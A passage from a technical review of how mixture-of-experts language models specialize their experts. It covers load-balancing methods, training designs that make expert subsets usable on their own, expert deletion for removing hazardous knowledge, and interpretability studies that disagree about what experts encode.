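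*Routing purity* measured specialization as the share of an expert's tokens that came from its most common language, averaged over experts. It excluded tokens such as digits and punctuation that do not clearly belong to one language. A separate score measured how evenly the router used the experts.

Falke and colleagues tested 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope, and found that scope mattered most. When they balanced each sequence separately, weakening the balancing loss raised purity but made expert use less even, and the trade-off was almost linear. Balancing over more sequences allowed both higher purity and more even use, and models that combined high purity with even use also had lower validation loss. With a large enough scope, the standard loss and three other balancing methods all worked well.

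They also tested the value of specialization by forcing the router to send each token to the experts for its language. When this rule covered the half of the tokens that were easiest to assign to a language, the model had a lower loss than any model with a fully learned router. When the rule covered every token, the loss was higher than with learned routing. Dividing the work by language therefore helped only for tokens that were specific to one language.

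Equally common languages with distinct scripts are about the easiest subjects to separate. To check whether the result held on ordinary text, Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. The experts were used about as evenly in all three cases, but balancing over more sequences lowered the loss, most of all on specialized text such as scientific papers and mathematics. They did not measure purity in these models because ordinary text has no reference routing to compare with.

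The benefit disappears under a common hardware rule that limits how many tokens each expert may process on a processor and skips the rest. Under strict limits, the small models did best with strong balancing over few sequences, because only locally even routing avoided skipped tokens, and the harm from skipping tokens outweighed the benefit of specialization.

A looser balancing rule increased both specialization and performance in these experiments, whereas a tighter limit on connections in the two-digit network increased specialization but lowered accuracy. The number of active experts stayed the same in each comparison, so the results don't show that expert sparsity causes specialization. The experts in Qiu and colleagues' models hardly specialized by subject under micro-batch balancing, even though only a small fraction of them ran per token.

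### Balancing without a loss term

The balancing loss changes the router's weights, so it competes with the task loss over what the router learns. The developer DeepSeek popularized an alternative in its model DeepSeek-V3, which adds an adjustable bias bᵢ to each expert's score. The layer runs the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ but still weights their outputs by sᵢ alone. After each training step, the bias changes by a small fixed amount η:

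bᵢ ← bᵢ + η if expert i had less than an equal share of the load

bᵢ ← bᵢ − η if it had more

Suppose a token's two best experts have scores of 0.40 and 0.35. The first has been overloaded and has a bias of −0.03, while the second has been underused and has a bias of +0.03. Adding the biases to the scores gives 0.37 and 0.38. In a layer that runs one expert per token, the token goes to the second expert, whose output is still weighted by its original score of 0.35.

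This method also depends on scope, the number of sequences over which load is measured. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, perplexity was 8.521 when the bias responded to the load in 4 sequences and 8.080 when it responded to the load in 512, which is close to the 8.038 obtained with the standard loss.

Hou and Yurtsever analyze the balancing loss and the bias as forms of feedback control. The pressure from the balancing loss depends only on the current imbalance. If the task keeps pushing toward uneven use of the experts, the two pressures cancel while some imbalance remains. The bias instead accumulates adjustments, so it keeps growing until the imbalance disappears. Hou and Yurtsever propose changing the bias in proportion to the imbalance rather than by a fixed step.

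To measure how each method affects specialization, they continued training OLMoE-1B-7B, a released model with 64 experts per layer and 8 active per token. One set of runs used a mixture of six kinds of text, and another used only code. They then computed the mutual information between a token's domain and the expert that received it, across seven domains. The maximum is ln 7, or 1.95 nats, and the released model had 0.141. An overload of 0.5 means the busiest expert received 50 percent more tokens than an equal share.

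| Balancing method | Overload, mixed text | Information, mixed text | Overload, code only | Information, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.146 | 5.79 | 0.137 |
| Standard loss | 0.88 | 0.135 | 4.29 | 0.110 |
| Bias, fixed steps | 0.34 | 0.145 | 0.46 | 0.074 |
| Bias, proportional steps | 0.07 | 0.145 | 0.11 | 0.074 |

On mixed text, the bias balanced the load much better, and routing kept almost all of its information about the domain. A bias that changes slowly responds to the load over many batches, so one domain's light use of an expert can offset another's heavy use. When the training data was only code, no other domain could offset the load, so balancing spread code over all the experts and routing lost about half of its information about the domain.

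The standard loss at its usual strength kept more information on code, but it left the busiest expert with more than five times its equal share. Hou and Yurtsever raised the loss's strength up to fortyfold. Each increase improved balance but removed more information, and the strongest setting still had worse balance and less information than the bias methods.

The router's weights still held much of the specialization that the bias hid. When Hou and Yurtsever set the bias to zero after training on code, the information rose from 0.074 to about 0.11 and the imbalance returned. Perplexity fell by 0.9 percent on code and by 2.6 percent on the mixed text, so the experts performed better on the tokens the router assigned them without the bias.

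The loss of information did not hurt learning of the new domain, since all four methods reached a perplexity of 2.19 on code. But the models with a bias forgot more, with their perplexity on the original mixture rising from 5.46 to almost 7.4, compared with 7.2 for the others. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that the code that the bias forced onto some experts overwrote what they had learned about other subjects.

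The highest value in the table is only about 7 percent of the maximum possible value. In this model, the expert that received a token is therefore a weak predictor of the token's domain, with or without balancing.

### Training the experts to differ

Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, balance the experts without counting tokens. They penalize the router when its expert vectors are not at right angles to each other and of length 1. The router then tends to give similar tokens similar scores, and the different directions of its vectors help spread tokens over the experts. The scores can preserve similarity only in the part of a token's representation that the router uses, which was 32 of 1,536 directions in their larger model.

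In a model with 3.1 billion parameters, perplexity was 8.304 with this method and 8.517 with the standard loss. It reached the standard loss's final result with 36 percent fewer training tokens. To check for redundancy, Omi and colleagues gave the same tokens to all the experts and compared their outputs. In the layer with the least overlap, the average similarity was 0.003 with their method and 0.024 with the standard loss, on a scale where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. The experts therefore computed more distinct functions, although this doesn't show that they handled distinct subjects.

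The comparison did not include the standard loss computed over a global batch, so part of the advantage may come from avoiding local balancing. Tests with a smaller model support this. The bias method alone gave a perplexity of 13.708, about the same as the new method's 13.685. Adding the standard loss to the bias method raised perplexity to 14.154 and increased the share of experts used within an average sequence from about half to nearly all. Qiu and colleagues had found this kind of local evenness harmful.

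Hu and colleagues keep the standard loss and add two others. One penalizes experts that respond similarly to the same token. The other rewards high-probability routes through neighboring layers, so that tokens that share an expert in one layer tend to share one in the next. In their largest standard model, adding these losses lowered perplexity from 9.68 to 9.48.

A different pair of losses from earlier work, also meant to encourage specialization, instead raised perplexity to 9.84 in the same test. These losses rewarded experts for producing unrelated outputs and the router for giving the experts widely differing scores.

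## Training groups of experts that work on their own

Experts can produce very different outputs and still be useless without one another. A stricter test of specialization is to pick a subject, delete most of the experts, and check whether the model can still answer questions about it. A model that passes could also run in less memory, because a mixture-of-experts model normally has to keep all its experts loaded.

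To choose which experts to keep, a developer runs the model on a few example questions from the subject and averages the router's scores for each expert over all the tokens. The developer then keeps the experts with the highest averages in each layer and deletes the rest.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found that an ordinary mixture-of-experts model does badly on this test because the tokens of a single text use most of its experts. They designed a training method that makes small groups of experts usable on their own.

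### One pool of experts per document

The method relies on the fact that tokens in the same document usually share a subject. During training, the router picks a pool of d experts for each document, and every token in the document has to choose its active experts from that pool. The pool consists of the d experts with the highest average score over the document's T tokens:

average score of expert i = (1/T) · Σ pᵢ(t)

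Here pᵢ(t) is the router's score for expert i on token t. The method needs no subject labels, only the boundaries between documents.

The model's announcement, Ai2's *EMO* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the example of a layer with 10 experts, a pool of 4 and 2 active experts per token. Suppose a document has only three tokens, with these scores:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 | Experts 7–10, each |
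|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Second token | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Third token | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.025 |

Experts 1 to 4 have the highest averages and form the pool. In an ordinary model, the first token would use experts 1 and 6, but expert 6 is outside the pool. The layer divides the token's four remaining scores by their sum, 0.60, which gives 0.50, 0.17, 0.25 and 0.08. The token therefore uses experts 1 and 3.

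Wang and colleagues draw a new pool size for each document, with every size from the number of active experts to the total number of routed experts equally likely. A model trained with a fixed pool size works well only with that many experts. In shorter training runs with the pool fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 32 experts kept, but only 33.6 with all of them. Training with random pool sizes raised these scores to 37.0 and 38.1. Random sizes also make the limit on which experts each document can use fairly loose. In a model with 8 active and 127 routed experts, the average pool has about 68 experts, and only about a fifth of documents have a pool of 32 or fewer.

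The pool rule would conflict with load balancing within a micro-batch, so Wang and colleagues balanced the load across many documents instead, which also made training more stable.

### Results with most experts deleted

The main model has 128 experts in each layer, one of which is always active, and uses about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens and trained an ordinary model with the same architecture on the same data. They grouped the exam subjects into areas such as physics, law and history and chose a separate set of experts for each. The table shows the scores of the model trained with pools. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

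| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered scores on the two exams by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered them by about 3. The same cuts lowered the ordinary model's scores by about 10 and 15 points.

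These losses are somewhat larger than they look, because guessing scores 25 on MMLU. The full model scores only 17.8 points above that, and going down to 16 experts removes about a sixth of that margin. A loss of 15 points would leave the ordinary model scoring barely better than guessing.

Performance depends on which experts are kept. Randomly chosen subsets quickly fell to chance as they shrank. A single example question, presented with a few worked answers, was enough to select a good subset. Easy-EP, a more elaborate selection method, helped the ordinary model when many experts remained, but the model's performance still collapsed when few did.

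Wang and colleagues also compared subsets with small models, each trained from scratch on 130 billion tokens. Subsets of 32 and 8 experts matched or beat models of the same size on specific subjects. The subsets did worse on the exams' "other" category, which Wang and colleagues leave out of their averages because it mixes general topics instead of covering a single subject. This result fits the idea that each group covers a limited area, but it also means that a small subset is a poor general-purpose model.

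Sorting tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their router scores produced clusters that matched topics such as health, US politics and film reviews. In the ordinary model, the clusters matched word classes such as prepositions and definite articles. The pool rule pushes tokens from the same document towards the same cluster, but nothing in it makes the router give two different health articles the same experts, so the model must have learned this grouping.

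### What the full model loses

Wang and colleagues describe the full model as matching the ordinary one. This holds on MMLU, but the model trained with pools scored lower on the other four sets of tests:

| Tests | Ordinary, 130 billion tokens | With pools, 130 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | With pools, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 60.1 | 59.1 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
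| Five tests with written answers | 51.0 | 49.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 37.5 | 38.1 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.2 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The average gap is 0.7 points after the shorter training and 1.0 after the longer one. Some of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the ordinary model leads on the same four sets both times. The gap of 1.8 points on written answers is the most convincing, because those tests contain almost 40,000 questions.

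If scores on the written-answer tests rise linearly with the logarithm of training text, the ordinary model would have reached 57.9 after about 650 billion tokens. Modularity would then lower scores on these tests about as much as removing roughly a third of the training data, but would not lower them on MMLU. This is a rough estimate from two data points, and part of the gap may come from tuning, since Wang and colleagues tuned both the learning rate and the strength of load balancing for the ordinary model, but only the learning rate for the one with pools.

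How the penalty changes with model size is unknown, because the comparison covers two amounts of training but only one size, which is small by current standards.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary model could become modular late in training. They trained it normally on 1 trillion tokens, then applied the pool rule for a final 50 billion. The full model scored 42.3 on MMLU, and subsets of 32 and 16 experts scored 38.8 and 35.4. These subsets did clearly worse than those of the model trained with pools throughout, but much better than the ordinary model's. The full model also scored 13.0 on GSM8K, so applying the rule late may be a compromise that takes less compute.

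### Experts trained on chosen subjects

A more direct way to get a math expert is to train it on math. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of the language model Llama-2 7B and trained one each on math, code and Wikipedia. They then combined these copies and the original into one mixture-of-experts model, using the blocks that process each token separately as the experts and averaging the four models' remaining weights. Finally, they trained the combined model on all the data.

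The separate copies became specialists but got worse in other areas. Math training raised the score on GSM8K from 14.7 to 39.5 but lowered the score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 58.5 to 37.1. The combined model avoided most of this loss. Its average score across all tests was 47.9, compared with 44.5 for a dense model and 46.3 for a mixture-of-experts model that started with four identical experts. All three used the same training data.

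After the joint training, the experts were not used strictly for their own subjects. The router sent the school-level problems in GSM8K mainly to the code expert and the original model's expert, and used the math expert more for harder problems. Without load balancing, the router sent most of the input to the math expert and almost none to the code expert. The subject of an expert's original training data therefore does not reliably predict which tasks will later depend on it.

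*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) left out joint training so that organizations could contribute experts without sharing their data. Each organization trains its expert alongside a frozen expert from a public model. Because every new expert learns to work with the same frozen one, the new experts also work together when combined. A version whose experts were trained without the frozen one averaged 38.8 over a set of tests, compared with 46.7 with it.

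Deleting FlexOlmo's news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. The removal is cleaner than most because the other experts never trained on the news data.

Training FlexOlmo's experts separately takes little computation but loses some of the benefit of the data. A version with four experts and some extra training for the router scored 47.8 on average. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with the same amount of data, which took twice the computation.

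Both methods need someone to sort the training text by subject. Ai2 points out that subject labels are expensive and often ambiguous, and that it is unclear which experts to use for a new subject.

### Mutual information without subjects

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, also wanted modules to form without labels. An earlier method, *Mod-Squad* (2022), had maximized the mutual information between labeled tasks and experts. ModuleFormer replaces the tasks with individual tokens and minimizes

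average entropy of the router's choice per token − entropy of the average choice

This has the same form as the loss that Rossigneux and Haroun used to make groups compete for images, so it rewards sharp choices and balanced use.

But sending each common word to its own module satisfies the loss just as well as sending each subject to its own module. If the modules divide up words, a text on any subject still needs all of them. Unlike this loss, the pool rule encourages different words in the same document to share experts.

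When Shen and colleagues fine-tune the model for a task, they also reward it for using fewer modules, then delete the ones it rarely uses. They compared their models only with dense ones. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the method, it did no better than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, and its performance fell sharply with fewer than 40 percent of the experts. The reproduction may have been imperfect, but Wang and colleagues note that the original results show a similar decline.

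### Removing a subject

Testing a model with only some of its experts can show that those experts are enough for a subject, but not that the subject depends on them, because the deleted experts may be able to handle it too. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability by deleting experts needs the ability to depend on them. Wang and colleagues discuss this use only as a possibility for future work.

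Ordinary models mostly lack groups of experts that work on their own. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports a test of six families of experts in a 128-expert model, with the hypotheses fixed in advance. Each family seemed to serve one language or ability, but only the Arabic family passed reliably. Even when other abilities survive the deletion of a group, this is weak evidence that the group is independent, because a model can lose many experts with little effect. In OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts in one early or middle layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average (*From Observation to Intervention*, 2026).

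In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models from the start so that knowledge of certain subjects could be removed later. Their design has a large core that is always active and a small module for each of four labeled subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's module, but updates the core only half the time. Switching off the module removes much of the model's knowledge of that subject.

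Each model's score on a subject was the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. Even a model that has never seen the subject scores well above zero, because general language skills help with any text.

In a test on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained without the unwanted topics. The method was most useful when half the training text had no labels. The model then scored 0.60 on the removed topics, compared with 0.85 when only the labeled text was filtered out. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, modular models performed similarly to models trained with full filtering. Roland and colleagues have not tested larger models, and they caution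 that closely overlapping abilities may be impossible to separate.

In a finished model, knowledge is already spread across the experts, so the developer has to move it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added eight new experts to each layer and trained them on biosecurity text, while general text trained only the original experts. They then deleted the new experts and disrupted the remaining representations of hazardous text in a "cleanup" step. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge on which guessing scores 25.

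| Version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Cleanup of the original model, no new experts | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same cleaned model with the new experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |

Just deleting the new experts left the model with about two thirds of the original model's advantage over guessing. Yet putting them back into the cleaned model restored nearly all of that advantage. The new experts and the rest of the model could each supply much of the same knowledge, so the training had partly copied the knowledge instead of moving it.

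The new experts mattered more than the original ones. In a second model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4 to 64.3, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether ordinary fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5 with the new experts in place, as a developer could, and then deleted those experts, the final score was only 42.8. When they fine-tuned the cleaned model without the new experts, as someone who downloaded the public version would, the score rose from 32.4 to 63.0.

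## What the experts in finished models specialize in

Developers train most mixture-of-experts models to predict text, without steering any expert toward a particular job. Researchers who study the finished models disagree about what the experts do. Some find that experts divide text by subject, while others find that they respond to surface features of words or carry out narrow operations. Some find a small core of experts that handles every subject, and others argue that routing simply follows the geometry of the model's internal representations.

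Two model reports from 2024 differ on whether experts specialize by topic. The developers of Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8 experts per token, were surprised to find no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that the router chose. The OLMoE report described a router that chose markedly different experts for different domains. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's experts show little specialization because they started as copies of a block from a dense model.

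Both reports relied on counting how often the router chose each expert on text of known origin. Hou and Yurtsever's measurements of OLMoE showed that such counts can differ between subjects and still reveal little about a single token. Ilya Lasy, Nora Yinuo Cai and Kola Ayonrinde repeated the count for *RouterInterp* on a large collection of mixed text. The router divided tokens from each source among the experts in roughly the same proportions as tokens from the whole collection.

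### One neuron per concept

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Jeremy Herbst, Stefan Wermter and Jae Hee Lee examined the neurons inside the experts. They tested six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones with *sparse probing*, which measures how few neurons are enough to recognize a concept. The 58 concepts included parts of speech, elements of computer code and parts of mathematical formulas. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without it, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If a classifier using one neuron does about as well as one using 64, that neuron is close to monosemantic for the concept.

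In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often came close to the best possible score, while the dense models usually needed several. OLMoE scored higher than a dense model from the same developer with seven times as many active parameters. Scores also rose as routing became sparser, as the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues had suggested. They were noticeably lower for Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, than for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 percent.

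However, the sparser models also had more chances to score well. Herbst and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of each dense model and on every expert in every layer of each mixture-of-experts model, then reported the best probe for each concept. That was the best of 36 probes for the dense Qwen3-4B, of 256 for Mixtral and of 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. If all the probes were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best one would be about 2.1 standard deviations above the average with 36 probes, 2.8 with 256 and 3.7 with 6,144. Chance alone would therefore produce a trend in the same direction as the reported one.

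Each expert's probe also used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. With 5,000 tokens per concept, an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 312, leaving 78 for testing, compared with 1,250 test tokens for a dense model. Smaller test sets give noisier scores, which further inflates the best score among many probes.

Filtering can also leave unequal numbers of tokens with and without the concept. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found. On balanced data, a classifier that always answers "yes" scores 0.67. If 95 percent of an expert's tokens have the concept, the same classifier scores 0.97 without using any neuron.

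Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they report no control for it or for the number of probes. They chose the best probe to compare the upper limits of the two designs. Their results support the claim that, for most of these concepts, at least one expert has a clean neuron after the router has filtered the tokens, but they are weak evidence that a typical neuron is cleaner. A fairer test would split the dense layers into as many groups of neurons as there are experts and probe each group on equally small and unbalanced sets of tokens.

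### Narrow jobs or many small ones

Herbst and colleagues also described whole experts. For each one, they gave a language model 20 short passages in which the expert's weighted output was largest and the words that this output made more likely, then asked for a one-sentence label. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in mathematical formulas. Another completes the vocabulary of role-playing games, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad subjects or individual words.

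A second language model then used each label to tell 10 of the expert's passages from 10 that belonged to other experts. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. All the passages came from the experts' strongest responses, so the test shows little about an expert's weaker responses.

In a further test, Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. The router consistently chose the experts on their own prompts, which is the informative result. The matching expert was also usually among the eight largest contributors to the expected word, but OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 percent of the time, less often than the 87.5 percent expected by chance.

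Their numerical evidence that experts do not specialize in broad subjects is also weaker than it looks. They grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes depart from the average for its layer. In late layers, the scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But merging clusters cannot raise this kind of score, so a subject specialist would also tend to score higher with finer clusters. The coarse clusters do not correspond to subjects either, since one of the ten consists of word stems such as "analys" and "correl".

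Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde tested the same labeling method under stricter conditions. They sampled from all passages in which the router chose the expert, not only those with the strongest responses, and mixed 15 such passages with 85 others. The average F1 score was 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26. For 19 percent of the OLMoE experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero.

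Herbst and colleagues describe a similar failure. One expert was labeled as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 passages. The expert also completed words such as "jungle" and "answers", file paths, and web addresses. An expert may therefore have a clear specialty when its output is strongest but process much more varied text overall. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in single units of their softmax linear models.

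Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde propose *superposed specialization*, in which each expert serves many small, unrelated domains. Text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so topics have to share experts. Those that rarely appear together can do so with little interference, much as rare features can share a unit. Balancing the load over only a few sequences increases the need for sharing.

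Researchers tested whether each expert serves one coherent domain. They trained sparse autoencoders and, for each expert, selected the 20 learned features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They sorted written descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert served one domain, its features should share a cluster. If features were assigned to clusters at random, 20 of them would cover about 16.6 clusters. The experts averaged 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

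This rules out one narrow topic per expert, but not a loose preference for a subject. An expert that prefers medical text could easily have features in separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and drugs. The averages are well below the random figure, which Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde take as a sign that the experts keep some thematic coherence. Their own explanations, which list several kinds of text for each expert, scored 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b. These scores are higher than those of the one-sentence labels, but much of the routing remains unexplained.

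### Which expert supplies a feature

Routing shows which experts receive a token, but not how much each contributes to the result. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured contributions in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each layer. Before its cutoff for weak features, the autoencoder computes a feature's activation as w · y + b, where y is the layer's output, w is the feature's direction and b is a constant. Since y is the sum of the experts' outputs uⱼ, weighted by the router weights gⱼ, the activation splits exactly into one part per expert:

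w · y + b = Σ gⱼ (w · uⱼ) + b

Zhuo and colleagues kept the positive part of each expert's contribution to a feature and averaged each expert's share over 1.5 billion tokens. The shares were much more uneven than the router weights. In layer 30, the expert with the largest router weight had 23 percent of the total on average, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51 percent of the positive contributions. They called an expert dominant for a feature if its overall share was at least 20 percent. In each layer, more than half of the roughly one million features had exactly one dominant expert.

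Zhuo and colleagues chose four experts in layer 30 as clear examples, and a language model then judged descriptions of the features that each expert dominated. For one expert, 87 percent of the descriptions concerned the programming language Java, compared with 2 percent for features from the other experts. The other three experts specialized in web page design (79 percent), geometry (78 percent), and arithmetic and polynomials (59 percent). Another expert, outside these four, combined algorithms with exercise and health, which looks like superposed specialization.

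These results depend on weighting every feature equally, whether it appears in a handful of documents or in every paragraph. The expert on algorithms and health has features that suggest those two subjects, but the router mostly sends it words such as "the", "and" and "of". Part of the reason is that a common word can carry information about its context, so the token alone reveals little about what the expert does with it.

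Not all the experts specialized in a subject. When a language model sorted the 128 experts by their labels, it put 28 under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. Another 36 dealt with punctuation, document structure, languages, names and similar features. So the same layer can contain some experts that fit the subject account and others that fit the surface-feature account.

### A standing committee

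Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that serve every subject. They sorted the MMLU exam's subjects into nine domains and ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each domain, they averaged the router's scores in each layer and listed the highest-scoring experts, taking as many as the layer runs per token.

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared two lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on at least one. The average was about 0.87 in all three models, which means that two lists of eight would share about 7.4 experts. Most of the routing weight also went to a few experts. They call the most consistently high-ranking experts a *standing committee*. A committee had one to five members and received up to 70 percent of a layer's routing weight.

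The study measures the router's scores only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts on different subjects usually end the same way and require the same kind of answer at that token. High overlap there does not show that the same experts handle chemistry and law while the model processes the question. A few experts are also unlikely to receive this much weight on all tokens, since load balancing would work against it.

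Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 samples of ordinary web text in ten languages, comparing four groups of languages instead of nine subjects. They tested only DeepSeek-V2-Lite this time. Small committees appeared again, and they received 12 to 66 percent of the routing weight in the layers the team reported. Only 8 of the 28 committee members on web text were also in the same layer's committee on exam questions, though about one would match by chance. A small committee therefore seems to form on both kinds of text, but much of its membership depends on the text.

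To test whether the committees matter, Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed a committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this cut accuracy on the exam from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. In the deepest of these layers, only about 5 percent of the answers it did give were right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The intervention may have damaged the model's ability to answer in the required format more than its knowledge or reasoning. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not compare the committees with random experts or equally busy ones.

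### Similar representations, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation for these patterns in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. A router multiplies a token's hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, by a matrix P. For two tokens, the difference between their router scores has an upper limit:

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector and, for P, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Similar hidden states must therefore receive similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version that uses the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and they confirm the pattern in five models.

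Very different hidden states can still receive the same scores if they differ only in ways that the router ignores. The paper's summary calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but its measurements support only "sufficient", because tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had similar scores.

Hidden states depend on context as well as on the word. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to many of the same experts in everyday text as in code, but in later layers it went to increasingly different ones. An earlier report on the model OpenMoE had described routing as independent of context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute that finding to too little training.

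Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's results also support caution about the committees. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts diverged once the model began to write its answer to the question. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on one handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts rose by less than 10 percent, but the loss on generated text rose substantially. They suspect the similarity comes from the model's fixed way of starting its answers with reasoning, and they found no comparable effect in a model without such reasoning.

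Solutions to the same mathematical problem do not reliably use the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60 percent of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. The writing model's style apparently mattered about as much as the problem. All these texts were mathematical, so the result does not show that different subjects use the same experts. In a separate comparison, texts from a mathematical collection and from general web pages tended to have less similar hidden states and to use different experts.

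The geometric account is compatible with specialization by subject, because a linear router can separate code from legal text if the model represents them differently. The account explains how routing patterns arise, but not what the hidden states mean or what an expert computes from the tokens it receives.

### Specialized neurons in mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, suggest that specialization by subject may be easier to find in individual neurons than in whole experts. In six models, they scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons for each of nine kinds of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 percent of their selected neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to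 24 percent.

The neurons selected for only one kind of text were concentrated in 13 to 23 percent of the experts, on average. Those experts also contained neurons for other kinds of text, and the router tended to favor each expert for the kind of text that was overrepresented among its neurons. Part of this link arises because the score includes the router's weight. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted for how often the router used each expert, the median correlation across experts fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, depending on the model.

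Task format also made a large difference. Multiple-choice and free-answer texts with the same content or language shared only about 35 percent of their selected neurons, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60 percent. Experts that look specialized or shared on multiple-choice exams may therefore behave differently when the model writes freely.

### Which disagreements are about facts

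Four of these studies examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, so differences between models cannot explain their different conclusions.

| Study | Measure | Result for Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| *The Expert Strikes Back* | Fit of short labels to each expert's strongest responses | F1 often above 0.9 |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Overlap of top experts at the end of exam questions in nine domains | 0.87 on average |
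| Zhuo and colleagues | Experts' shares in the activation of output features | One dominant expert for more than half of the features |
| Zhou and colleagues | Location of the neurons selected for only one kind of text | 83 percent in about 16 percent of the experts |

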